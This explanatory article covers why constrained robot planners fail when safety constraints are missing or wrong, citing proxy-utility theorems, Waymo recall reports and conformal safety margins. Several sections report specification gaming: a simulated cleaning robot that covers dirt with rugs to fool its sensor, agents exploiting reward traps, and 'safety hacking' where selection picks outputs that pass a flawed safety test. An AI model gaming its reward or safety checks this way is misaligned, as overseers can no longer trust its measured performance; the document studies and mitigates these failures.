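Kim criticises papers that assume the third condition instead of proving it. The theorems in those papers then show only that a robot is safe if some controller keeps it safe. To prove the condition for a real robot, designers need a dynamics model whose errors stay within known bounds. The second condition covers only the constraint that the designers wrote down. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) says that most filters assume the relevant hazards are already known.

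## What goes wrong when a constraint is missing?

When a constraint is missing, a planner can choose a dangerous trajectory that satisfies every constraint it was given. Hard constraints only remove trajectories, and the cost function still ranks the rest with the same gaps and errors. Enforcing the existing constraints more strictly doesn't help, because a planner that never violates its constraint about people can still send the robot across a wet floor if no constraint covers wet floors.

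### A detour across a wet floor

Suppose room B of the two-room example also has a shorter detour around the person. It takes 12 s instead of 20 s but crosses a freshly mopped strip of floor, where the robot's wheels may slip. The designer tested the robot only on dry floors, so neither the cost function nor the constraint accounts for wet ones.

| Path in room B | Time | Seconds within 1 m | Crosses wet floor | Cost with w = 3 | Meets "never within 1 m" |
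|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 10 s | 2 | no | 16 | no |
| Short detour | 12 s | 0 | yes | 12 | yes |
| Long detour | 20 s | 0 | no | 20 | yes |

The constraint rules out the direct path, so the planner takes the faster of the other two, which crosses the wet floor. This plan has the lowest cost of the feasible paths, but it is unsafe. Replacing the constraint with a penalty would not help, since any weight above 1 leads to the same path.

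Without a rule about people, the robot would have taken the direct path and stayed on dry floor. Adding a correct constraint therefore moved it from one hazard to another. Whether that is an improvement depends on how the designer weighs a fall against two seconds of closeness to a person.

It is possible to say how much such a mistake can cost. Let J(τ) be the cost that the designer wrote and H(τ) the harm that the designer left out, in the same units, so that the real cost is J + H. Let τ̂ be the planner's choice and τ* the feasible trajectory with the lowest real cost. The planner minimises J, so J(τ̂) is no higher than J(τ*), and therefore:

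[J(τ̂) + H(τ̂)] − [J(τ*) + H(τ*)] ≤ H(τ̂) − H(τ*)

The loss can be as large as the difference in omitted harm, and nothing in the planning problem limits that difference. If the designer would accept a delay of up to 30 s to avoid the wet floor, the short detour has a real cost of 42 s and the long one 20 s, a loss of 22 s. If the robot is carrying glass vials and the designer would accept up to 300 s, the planner makes the same choice, but the loss is 292 s. A constraint H(τ) ≤ h would limit the loss to h, as long as the harm is never negative, but the designer has to know about the harm to write it.

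### Why the best plan runs along the edge

Planners also tend to use up any safety margin that the constraints leave them. If a robot moving at 1 m/s has to cross a 10 m hall with a person standing halfway along the straight line, the shortest path that stays 1 m from the person takes 10.20 s, and the shortest that stays 1.5 m away takes 10.45 s. If the cost is travel time and the rule is "never within 1 m", the planner chooses the first path, which passes half a metre closer to the person to save a quarter of a second, and it would do so even if it saved only a millisecond.

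Optimal plans often lie at the edge of the allowed set because a plan strictly inside it can change slightly in any direction without breaking a rule. Such a plan can be optimal only if none of those small changes lowers the cost. Kiemel and Kröger's simulated arm, which was rewarded for speed, also moved close to its limits.

A designer who set 1 m as the minimum distance, expecting the robot to stay farther away most of the time, will get 1 m every time. The extra space would also have protected against things nobody listed, such as a person stretching out an arm or pushing a trolley. Keeping a clearance term in the cost function alongside the constraint can make the robot stay farther away than the minimum, but the designer must again choose a weight for that term.

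### What happens to attributes that the proxy omits

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general version of this result. They studied a robot that maximises a proxy utility, a formula that includes only some of the things a person cares about. Their model makes these assumptions:

- The world has L attributes that matter to the person, and the person's utility rises with each one.
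- Resources are limited. The possible states satisfy C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with each attribute, so lowering one attribute makes room to raise another.
- Each attribute has a lowest possible value.
- The proxy depends on fewer than L attributes and rises with each one that it includes.
- The robot keeps changing the world until the proxy reaches its highest possible value, or rises without limit if there is no highest value.

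In their first theorem, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. Their proof is that if an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. That would increase the proxy, so the state wouldn't be final. They point out that this isn't always bad, because the lowest value of some attributes may be harmless.

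The second theorem covers the harmful case. For any level of utility, however low, the robot eventually pushes the person's utility down to that level or below if the lowest possible value of even one omitted attribute is low enough. This holds for every incomplete proxy exactly when the possible states above each level of utility form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, a large enough change in any direction must make the world either impossible or undesirable. This condition is met if, for example, each attribute matters less and less, relative to the resources it uses, as it increases. The result doesn't depend on the robot's search algorithm.

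Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends online content. It has four attributes, whose squares can add up to at most 100, and utility is their sum. The same formula can describe a delivery robot with scores for speed, battery life, distance from people and care on slippery floors. Suppose no score can fall below 0, the robot starts with scores of 3, 3, 6 and 6, and the designer tells it to maximise speed plus battery life. The results depend on what else the designer constrains:

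| Constraint | Speed | Battery life | Distance from people | Care on slippery floors | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| None | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |
| Distance stays at 6 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 6 | 0 | 17.3 |
| Distance and care both stay at 6 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 6 | 6 | 19.5 |

Constraining distance alone prevents most of the loss, but the person is still worse off than before the robot started. The robot makes the person better off only when both constraints are in place.

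The example is mild because the scores can't fall below 0. In the general model, a minimum requirement on one attribute raises only that attribute's lowest possible value. The second theorem requires only one omitted attribute that can fall far enough, so a designer could constrain all the others and still get arbitrarily low utility.

Holding every omitted attribute at its starting value does solve the problem, provided the proxy matches the person's utility for the remaining attributes, because any gain in the proxy is then an equal gain for the person. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that this is hard, since the omitted attributes are presumably numerous and unknown. Their other remedy is for the person to revise the proxy regularly while the robot works.

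For motion planning, the strongest assumption is that lowering one attribute always allows another to increase. But a robot gains nothing by crossing a wet floor that isn't on its way. A single trip also ends before the robot can do unlimited damage. So although the theorems show that more thorough optimisation eventually makes the result worse when an omitted attribute competes with the cost function, they don't imply that every planner with a missing constraint will fail.

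### A cleaning robot that hides the dirt

Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a small simulation in which one can list every way of cheating. A robot operates on a grid of 25 cells, with one bin and four dirty cells. It can move in four directions, vacuum, or cover dirt with a rug. Vacuuming picks up one unit of dirt, which the robot must take to the bin before it can pick up another. Each run lasts 40 steps.

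A cheap sensor counts the cells that are empty or covered, so its reading starts at 20 and can reach 24. The true score counts only dirt that reaches the bin. Osei first ran two simple hand-written policies on 20 random layouts, and their average sensor readings were almost the same. The policy that covered every patch of dirt averaged 24.0 on the sensor and 0 on the true score, while the one that delivered the dirt averaged 23.9 on the sensor and 3.6 on the true score.

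Osei then trained a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the long-run reward of each action, rewarding it for changes in the sensor reading. The network also received small extra rewards for approaching dirt or the bin, of a type proven not to change which policy is best. After 500 runs, the robot had covered two patches and delivered nothing, scoring 23 on the sensor and 0 on real cleaning.

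A second robot trained with an added cost for two exploits:

cost = (number of times the robot covers dirt) + (1 if the run ends while it is carrying dirt)

This robot also scored 23 on the sensor, but it covered nothing and delivered two of the four units.

The two exploits account for the whole gap between the sensor and the truth. By the end of a run, any dirt that has disappeared from the sensor's view is under a rug, in the bin or still in the robot. Each unit raises the sensor reading by 1. It also raises either the true score or the cost by 1, but never both. Adding up the units gives an exact identity:

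proxy = true + cost

Here "proxy" is the total rise in the sensor reading during the run. If a hard cap kept the cost at or below K, it would follow that:

true ≥ proxy − K

This would hold on every run, not just on average. With K = 0, the robot could raise the sensor reading only by real cleaning. It could still satisfy the bound by doing nothing, since both scores would then be zero. To enforce the cap, the robot would also have to plan ahead and refuse to pick up dirt that it no longer had time to deliver, just as a moving robot has to brake before it reaches a wall.

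The experiment didn't test such a cap. Osei used a fixed penalty of 2 for each unit of cost and 20 demonstrations of honest cleaning, which supplied half of every training batch. The second robot also trained for 800 runs instead of 500. In an earlier version, new experience overwrote the demonstrations in the robot's memory, and its true score fell back towards the first robot's. The demonstrations therefore probably account for much of the improvement, but no comparison separated their effect from the penalty's.

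The penalty seems to have stopped only one of the two exploits. Osei reports that the second robot's final run had a proxy total of 3, a true score of 2 and a cost of 1. The robot covered nothing, so the cost must come from dirt that it was still carrying at the end, although Osei describes the policy as free of this behaviour. The numbers suggest a reason. Covering dirt earns 1 and immediately loses 2, but the penalty for undelivered dirt arrives only at step 40. With the discount factor of 0.95, picking up dirt at least 14 steps before the end is worth more than the later penalty takes away. (The first robot's figures are also off by one, since a sensor that starts at 20 and rises by the reported total of 2 should read 22.)

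The guarantee depends on listing every exploit. If the designer had forgotten about the rug and left the first term out of the cost, the results would be:

| What happens to the four units | Proxy | True | Cost with both terms | Cost without the covering term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot delivers all four | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| It delivers three and is still carrying the fourth | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
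| It covers all four | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

A cap of zero on the shorter cost would allow the robot to cover everything. The formula would then give a lower bound of 4 on the true score, which would actually be 0. Forgetting the other term would be less serious, because the robot can carry only one unit, so the bound could be wrong by at most 1. How serious an omission is therefore depends on how far the robot can exploit it, and a designer who has overlooked an exploit can't estimate that.

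In this gridworld, the list is complete because there are only six actions and only three things that can happen to the dirt. Osei warns that the identity may fail in environments where outcomes don't divide so neatly. A real cleaning robot could push dirt under a sofa, block the sensor or spread the dirt too thinly to detect.

In another gridworld, from *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026), a constrained algorithm failed to stop an exploit. Three trap cells each gave a misleading reward on every visit, while reaching the goal gave a larger reward but ended the run. An ordinary learning algorithm visited the traps about 43 times per run, and so did constrained policy optimization, the constraint-based algorithm from the Safety Gym comparison. That is the expected result if its constraint did not cover the traps. The algorithm could then satisfy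 the constraint perfectly while still exploiting the reward, as Singha notes of safe reinforcement learning in general.

### A missing rule or a bad prediction?

A robot may slip on a wet floor because it had no rule about wet floors, or because it had one but failed to see the water. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned models that predict the results of a robot's actions, treats these as different failures. In the first, the reward, cost or constraint that the planner uses to judge its plans omits the hazard. In the second, the hazard is included, but an error in the predicted state or cost makes the planner underestimate it.

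One way to tell a missing constraint from a wrong prediction is to imagine giving the planner perfect predictions. If it would still cross the wet floor, a constraint is missing; otherwise, the prediction was wrong. A better camera or dynamics model can't supply a missing constraint, and another constraint about wet floors won't help a robot that mistakes water for a shiny dry surface. In both cases, the planner can report a plan with no violations, because it checks only the listed constraints and only against its own predictions.

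Investigators usually can't tell from the outcome alone which failure occurred. The survey recommends tracing an accident back to the earliest faulty step. This requires records of what the robot observed, what it predicted for each option, which plan it chose and what its motors did. Investigators outside the company rarely have all of these.

### Rules in Waymo's recalls

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, files recall reports with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. These reports show how hard it is to tell whether a constraint was missing, though in some cases a rule clearly failed. Waymo filed NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) after 16 collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. It attributes the problem to how the software detected the barriers or how it responded to them. Either could explain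 the collisions, so the collisions aren't evidence of a missing rule.

A flooded road is a much closer match to the wet floor. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit on 20 April 2026. The car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. The fault was therefore in the response. Either the software had no rule requiring it to stop, or something else overrode that rule. A soft penalty might also make a car slow down without stopping, but the filing doesn't describe how the software decides.

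As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads when and where the risk of flooding was higher. This is a hard constraint on where and when the cars may drive. It makes a dangerous encounter less likely, but it doesn't change what a car does if it meets an unexpected flood.

In the school-bus recall, the software had the right rule but no instruction that staying stopped took precedence over clearing the way for the bus. US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and stay stopped until it has finished loading. Waymo's cars stopped, but some set off again too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that the software had features to avoid getting in the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. When the software determined that a waiting car was blocking the bus, the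 car drove on.

These features had not caused this problem until a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. After that, the software sometimes classified the car as being in the way. The wrong priority had gone unnoticed because the two rules had not conflicted in this situation before, much as a weight of 3 seemed adequate until the robot entered room B. Waymo corrected the priority in all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November 2025. It knew of 12 traffic citations related to the behaviour and no collisions.

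The correction may not have been enough. On 24 November 2025, an NHTSA official asked Waymo about 19 incidents that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the regulator found that most of the reported incidents had happened after the date when Waymo said the fix was complete.

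Construction zones involved both kinds of failure. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in Phoenix in April 2026 in which Waymo cars failed to recognise signs closing a ramp and drove past them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed freeway lanes. Waymo gives two possible causes for these, which may have acted together. One is that the software wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, and the other is that it didn't recognise the construction zone. The remedy improved recognition, gave construction zones a higher priority, and made cars slow down when they might be in one.

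All of Waymo's driverless cars had the new software by 29 June, but cars continued to enter closed lanes. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that California banned them from its freeways from 11 November, after three entered an active construction closure on Highway 101. Waymo then recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles over problems with closed freeway lanes and police hand signals, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The new incidents alone don't show whether the cars failed to recognise the closures or again prioritised something else.

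## What goes wrong when a constraint is present but wrong?

A wrong constraint can permit a dangerous movement or forbid a safe one, and the same mistake can do both in different places. Forbidding a safe movement is harmless only when the robot has another safe option. A more thorough search for a good plan can also make matters worse, because it is more likely to find the dangerous movements that a faulty constraint permits.

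When a planner checks a constraint, it compares a measurement with a limit:

m(x̂ₖ) ≤ L

Here x̂ₖ is the state the dynamics model predicts for step k, m is the quantity the designer chose to limit, and L is the limit. The designer can choose the wrong quantity or set the wrong limit, a sensor or learned classifier can misread the quantity, and the dynamics model can predict the wrong state.

| What is wrong | Example | Dangerous error | Overcautious error |
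|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | Edge of a forbidden zone | The zone is too small | The zone blocks a usable route |
| Quantity | Time outside the lane | The car may drift at high speed | The car may not steer around a pothole |
| Reading | Wet-floor detector | It misses water | It reports water on a dry floor |
| Prediction | Stopping distance | The robot needs more room than predicted | The robot brakes too early |

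### A limit in the wrong place

Suppose a site drawing shows a patch of wet concrete 0.3 m to the left of its real position, which is within the range of typical alignment errors on the construction floors described earlier. A robot that passes on the right along the edge of the drawn patch puts its wheels 0.3 m into the real concrete. A robot that passes on the left unnecessarily avoids a 0.3 m strip of sound floor. The planner reports no violation in either case.

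The plan that minimizes the cost function often runs along the edge of the allowed set, so the robot tends to use the whole 0.3 m rather than enter it only occasionally. But once designers notice this kind of error, they can correct it by moving the limit.

### A limit on leaving the lane

Adjusting a constraint's limit doesn't help if the constraint measures the wrong quantity. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) gives the example of a car that has to leave its lane briefly to avoid a pothole or an animal. A rule against leaving the lane forbids this, so the car has to stop or, if it doesn't have room to stop, hit the obstacle.

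The designer could instead limit the time spent outside the lane. Suppose steering around a pothole at low speed takes 3 s, while even 1 s across the line is dangerous at high speed on a clear road. The limit would have to be at least 3 s to permit the first manoeuvre and less than 1 s to prevent the second. Low and colleagues point out that the right answer also depends on the size of the pothole, the animal's movements and the weather. A longer formula could include all of these, but they warn that an over-engineered rule may have unintended consequences.

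They propose learning the constraint from people or monitoring systems that label whole drives, or the first part of a drive, as acceptable or unacceptable. A neural network estimates the probability that a drive is still acceptable after each step as a product of factors between 0 and 1:

P(acceptable up to step k) = p₀ × p₁ × … × pₖ

A factor pₖ close to 1 means that step k added little evidence of a violation, while one close to 0 means that the step probably made the drive unacceptable. The algorithm uses −ln pₖ as the cost of step k in a constrained Markov decision process and searches for a policy whose drives are acceptable at least 90% of the time. Because the product of these factors can never rise, the method assumes that nothing the car does later can make up for a violation.

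In 12 simulated tasks, the method learned policies that met the constraints without being given the underlying cost or limit. But the labels came from a hidden rule with a fixed cost and a fixed limit of 25, so the results show that the method can learn a fixed rule from sparse labels, which is easier than learning when a car may leave its lane. The method also replaces a hand-written constraint with a learned one, which makes mistakes too. Before policy training, the network labelled between 89% and 97% of unfamiliar examples correctly, depending on the task.

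### Faulty readings and a faulty dynamics model

Roldan Sanchez and colleagues tested faulty readings and faulty predictions separately, in a smaller experiment than their comparisons of penalties and constraints. A simulated robot had to get around a forbidden disk while staying inside a square workspace, and it could reach the goal without breaking either rule. They ran each version five times. A negative clearance means the robot broke a rule.

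| Version | Closest distance to goal | Smallest clearance from disk | Smallest clearance from boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 0.21 | −0.85 | 0.64 |
| Exact constraints | 0.23 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| Well-trained network | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Network trained on half the workspace | 3.31 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Exact distances plus random noise | 3.94 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| Exact constraints, wrong dynamics model | 0.23 | −0.27 | −0.45 |

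The robot stopped well short of the goal but stayed safe when the readings were noisy or the network was poorly trained. When the constraints were exact but the speed in its dynamics model was wrong by 80%, it reached the goal but violated the constraints in three of the five runs.

Noise may have made the planner cautious because the planner judges each plan by the worst of eight steps. Suppose the noise is independent at each step and has a standard deviation of 0.35. A plan that stays 0.35 clear of the disk throughout has an 84% chance of a safe reading at any one step, but only a 25% chance of eight safe readings in a row. A plan that goes 0.35 into the disk for three steps has about a 0.4% chance of passing. The planner therefore rejects many safe plans and accepts few unsafe ones.

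Other errors would not have this effect. If a sensor always overstated the clearance by 0.35, every plan that went less than 0.35 into the disk would pass. The poorly trained network's data covered only the area to the left of the disk, so it had to extrapolate to the goal. It happened to rate the area around the goal as unsafe, but its training did not guarantee this.

### When a classifier rates danger as safe

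Learned constraints can also fail by allowing unsafe actions. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a real robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate. A safety filter was supposed to lift the pan before the wax got hotter than 72°C. A filter trained on colour and thermal images did so in all 20 trials, but one trained on colour images alone failed 85% of the time, because colour images show melting but not temperature.

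In another task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that could be empty or full of rice. The researchers ran 50 trials with a full bottle. A model that used only colour images had predicted less than a 20% chance of a spill for more than half the movements that caused one. A model that also used a touch sensor made this mistake for only one movement.

A classifier based on colour images labelled the wax correctly 87% of the time, but that figure was misleadingly high because most of the examples were safe. When the researchers gave safe and overheated wax equal weight, its accuracy fell to 63%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. A classifier based on thermal images scored 98% on the same measure.

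When the colour-only wax model predicted several steps ahead, 14.9% of its predictions were false alarms and 1.8% were missed dangers. In one false alarm, it predicted that the wax would overheat while the arm was lifting the pan away from the heat. Such errors may help explain the filter's failures, since lifting the pan offers little advantage if it is predicted to be as dangerous as leaving it in place. The robot near the disk could respond to a false alarm by waiting, but waiting with a pan on a hotplate causes the accident.

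A planner's search can also favor actions that a classifier wrongly rates as safe. In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026) train a network on recorded data alone to estimate how dangerous each action is. They note that searching all possible actions for the least dangerous one produces danger estimates that are too low, because the search includes actions that the data don't cover. Their method limits the search to actions represented in the data and uses the higher of two networks' estimates.

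### Safety hacking

In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) analyse what happens when a system searches more candidates under an imperfect learned safety test. They define safety hacking as selecting a candidate that passes the test but violates the true safety requirement. Rejecting every candidate and returning nothing does not count.

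They study a simple procedure. It draws N candidates independently from a fixed distribution, discards those that fail the safety test, and returns the highest-scoring one that remains. For a single candidate and any score t, let:

- a be the probability that it is safe, passes the test and scores above t
- b be the probability that it is unsafe, passes the test and scores above t

Their main theorem bounds the probability of safety hacking for every choice of t:

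(1 − a)ᴺ − (1 − a − b)ᴺ ≤ P(safety hacking) ≤ 1 − (1 − b)ᴺ + (1 − a − b)ᴺ

The lower bound is the probability that at least one unsafe candidate that passed the test scores above t and no safe candidate does. In that case, the procedure must return an unsafe candidate.

Suppose a robot draws N random paths and follows the fastest one that its wet-floor detector passes. Each path has a 1% chance of crossing a puddle that the detector misses, and all such paths are faster than any safe path. The robot then chooses a wet path with probability 1 − 0.99ᴺ, which is 1% for one path, 63% for 100 and 99% for 500. The detector is equally accurate in each case, but a robot that draws more paths is more likely to draw one that the detector wrongly passes.

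A second theorem shows that the probability approaches 1 as N grows if there is a score threshold, which can change with N, for which N × a approaches zero while N × b grows without limit. This means that safe candidates become very rare at the highest scores while unsafe ones keep appearing there. A low average error rate doesn't prevent this. Wachi and colleagues construct a case in which only a fraction ε of all candidates are unsafe but pass the test, yet (1/ε) ln(1/δ) candidates are enough for safety hacking to occur with probability 1 − δ. If ε is 0.001, about 3,000 candidates give a 95% chance of safety hacking.

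In the simulation, 2.5% of the candidates that passed the test were unsafe, but their scores varied much more than those of the safe ones. The rate of safety hacking rose from 2.3% with one candidate to 99.96% with 8,192. When the system chose at random among the candidates that passed, the rate stayed near 2.5%.

Longer searches don't always have this effect. Wachi and colleagues also tested language models on 714 prompts meant to elicit harmful answers. With one scoring model, increasing the number of candidate answers from 1 to 256 raised the rate of safety hacking from 9.1% to 13.4%. With the same answers and safety filter but a different scoring model, the rate fell to 6.8%, because the highest-scoring answer was more often safe.

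The theorems also apply to a planner that draws complete trajectories independently, tests each one, and follows the best to the end. They don't cover tree search or the cross-entropy method, which uses the results of each round to decide where to search next. Wachi and colleagues suggest that such methods may amplify errors even more, but they don't prove it. Unlike a planner that follows one trajectory to the end, model predictive control carries out only the start of each plan, so a later check at closer range might detect the puddle.

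The condition on scores seems likely to hold in many motion-planning problems. A constraint usually changes a plan because the forbidden route has a lower cost, so a hazard that the detector misses will often lie on a shortcut. This can happen even when the cost function is correct, since the wet path may really be the fastest. An optimiser that always finds the lowest-cost permitted path would then choose the wet path every time. Wang and colleagues explain in their survey of learned world models that errors in a dynamics model can have the same effect, because a search selects the actions with the most favourable predictions.

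A planner can limit the effect by optimising less. For example, if it chooses at random from the fastest half of the paths that pass the test, unsafe paths can be at most twice as common among its choices as among all the paths that passed, however many it draws. Wachi and colleagues prove a more general bound. The robot gives up some speed, though, and can still choose an unsafe path. With the second scoring model, Wachi and colleagues' restrained method had a higher rate of safety hacking than ordinary selection (8.7% compared with 6.8%).

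### The cost of a safety margin

The most common remedy is to tighten the constraint by a margin δ:

m(x̂ₖ) ≤ L − δ

If the errors in the limit, the reading and the prediction never add up to more than δ, a robot that satisfies the tightened constraint also stays within the true limit. A margin of 0.4 m would keep the robot out of the misplaced concrete. But a margin can't help if the detector misses a puddle, because there is nothing to put a margin around. A margin would also make the lane rule worse by leaving the car even less room to avoid the pothole.

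A small increase in the required clearance can make a task impossible. A robot 0.6 m wide has 0.3 m of clearance on each side when centered in a corridor 1.2 m wide. It can pass through if the constraint requires 0.25 m, but not if it requires 0.35 m.

*Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning* (2026) measured a similar loss in performance by varying the strictness of a control barrier function, which limits how quickly the robot's clearance may shrink. At the strictest setting, the barrier function corrected 90.8% of the planner's steps, and only 46.8% of attempts reached the goal without a collision. A looser setting corrected 37.9% of steps and raised the success rate to 75.6%. Even at the strictest setting, about 10% of attempts reached the goal but hit an obstacle.

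### Training for the worst dynamics

Robust constrained reinforcement learning addresses errors in the dynamics model by training a policy to meet its constraint under a whole set F of possible dynamics:

max over f in F of E_f[Σ γᵏ c(xₖ, uₖ)] ≤ d

The policy must keep its expected cost within the limit d even under the dynamics in F that are worst for it. In *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues (2020) first showed why this might be necessary. They trained ordinary constrained policies on simulated robots, then changed properties such as limb length or pole mass. The further these properties were from their training values, the more the policies exceeded their limits.

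They then trained robust policies on three altered versions of each robot and tested them on nine or ten others. The average excess over the limit fell from 0.18 or 0.19, depending on the learning algorithm, to 0.10. The policies also earned more reward on average than the ordinary constrained ones. But the limits were only 0.1 or 0.115 in four of the six tasks, so the remaining excess was large. In one task, the robust policies stayed so far below the limit that they may have been too cautious.

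Mankowitz and colleagues chose the altered versions by hand and gave no guarantee that each training update would improve the robust policy. Sun, He and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch*, developed an algorithm with stronger guarantees. Each update first improves the worst-case reward, then brings the policy back within the constraint. They prove a bound on the worst-case violation after each update, but the bound is above zero and grows with the size of the update and with any error in finding the worst dynamics. In a grid-world task, their algorithm met the constraint while two others violated it during training, but in an easier task all three met it.

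Both methods protect the robot only if its real dynamics are in F or close to it. But if F is very large, the resulting policy may hardly move the robot. The theory also allows a different worst case for every state and action, so the policy may have to handle a floor that is slippery wherever slipping would do the most harm. The constraint still limits only an average, so an occasional serious accident remains possible.

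### Setting the margin from data

Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros (2026), in *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics*, choose the margin by measuring how far the robot departs from its plans. They use conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns past errors into a bound on the next one. It works as follows:

1. Collect a sample of planning problems, each with its own obstacles, start and goal.
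2. Plan with the approximate dynamics model, run the commands on the real robot, and record the largest deviation from the plan in each problem.
3. Sort the deviations. With 100 problems and a target of 90%, take the 91st smallest as the margin q.
4. For a new problem, enlarge every obstacle by q, shrink the goal region by q, and plan as usual.

If the new problem comes from the same distribution as the sample, its deviation is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the combined ranking, so it has a chance of at least 91/101, or about 90.1%, of being among the lowest 91. In that case, the robot avoids the real obstacles and ends inside the real goal region.

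The researchers tested this on a simulated car that moved 5% to 20% more slowly than its model predicted, and on a simulated quadrotor with a learned dynamics model and random disturbances. They set targets from 30% to 90% and tried 100 new problems at each. The share of plans the robot followed to within q exceeded the target every time. The quadrotor completed about 80% of its plans at the 30% target and 100% at the 90% target, compared with about 55% without a margin.

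These percentages count only the problems for which the planner found a plan. As the target rises, q grows and the planner finds fewer plans, although Natraj and colleagues report that the decline was moderate for the car and that the quadrotor's success rate stayed high. If a planner found plans for 80% of problems and the robot completed every plan, a fifth of the robot's tasks would still be undone.

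The margin can be wasteful because it is the same at every step and in every direction. On a straight path of 10 units, a car that is 20% slower than predicted ends up 2 units short. A margin of 2 units covers that error, but it also enlarges obstacles near the start by the same amount, where the car has hardly deviated from the plan.

The guarantee is also an average over problems. A robot that completed every task in open rooms but only half of those in cluttered ones would still complete 90% overall if four-fifths of its tasks were in open rooms. The guarantee would no longer apply if the robot then moved to a building with mostly cluttered rooms or slipperier floors. In theory, step 2 requires finding the largest deviation over every possible plan for each problem. The researchers approximated this with ten plans, which weakens the guarantee in practice.

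A sample of 100 problems can't support a target above about 99%, because the deviation on a new problem has a 1 in 101 chance of exceeding the largest one observed. By the same calculation, a failure probability of one in a million would require 999,999 problems. Collecting the data can also be dangerous, because the robot has to carry out plans with no margin. Nearly half of such plans failed for the quadrotor.

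This method corrects only the predicted motion and assumes that the planner knows where the obstacles are. Related methods can make a classifier more cautious. In their cooking experiments, Kim and colleagues used conformal calibration to adjust how readily the filter intervened before a possible spill. For the wax, they added thermal images during training to help the model learn about temperature, though the robot used only colour images afterwards. Both changes made the arm safer but more conservative.

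## What should the robot do when no plan satisfies every constraint?

When no plan satisfies every constraint, the robot can stop and ask for help, switch to a prepared manoeuvre, or break some of the constraints by as little as possible. Stopping often works for a slow robot indoors, but it can cause a crash on a motorway. Which constraints the robot breaks, and by how much, depends on how the designers measured and ranked violations, and they can get a ranking wrong just as they can get a weight in a cost function wrong.

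### How the feasible set becomes empty

Two reasonable rules can conflict. Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, give an example from Singapore's driving handbooks. One handbook suggests leaving a one-metre gap when passing a parked vehicle, and another prohibits crossing a solid double white line. If a car is badly parked beside such a line and the lane is too narrow for both cars and the gap, a driverless car can't pass without breaking one of these rules.

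Margins can also be too wide. The crowd planner in *CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) keeps extra distance from each pedestrian's predicted position, based on its recent prediction errors. After poor predictions, the zones it avoids around pedestrians can grow to cover every path, and a planner that treats them as hard constraints then has no solution.

Other road users can also leave a car with no feasible plan. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) gave a car's planner input showing two vehicles suddenly appearing about 12 m ahead, one in each lane, while the car was moving at 9.5 m/s. With braking limited to 3.5 m/s², the car needs 9.5²/(2 × 3.5), or about 12.9 m, to stop, and the vehicles are also moving towards it, so every plan hits one of them. Recursive feasibility doesn't prevent this, because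 the proof assumes that other road users behave as the model allows.

### Safe but stuck

A robot can stop even when it still has feasible plans. In Roldan Sanchez and colleagues' experiment, the planners that stalled in front of the forbidden disk met both hard constraints, because neither constraint required them to reach the goal.

A control barrier function can cause the same problem. Suppose a robot that sets its velocity directly is heading for a goal behind a long wall. Its planner always proposes driving straight towards the goal at 1 m/s, and the safety filter limits the robot's speed towards the wall to αd, where d is the distance to the wall. Close to the wall, the filter removes almost all of the proposed velocity that points into the wall and keeps the part that runs along it. The robot therefore slides along the wall to the point nearest the goal, where the whole proposed velocity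 points into the wall. The filter reduces that velocity to zero, and the robot stays there.

A robot stuck at a wall between it and its goal is deadlocked, although the filter found a safe command at every step. Relaxing the constraint would only drive the robot into the wall. The robot needs a planner that will propose a route around the end of the wall, even though it leads away from the goal at first.

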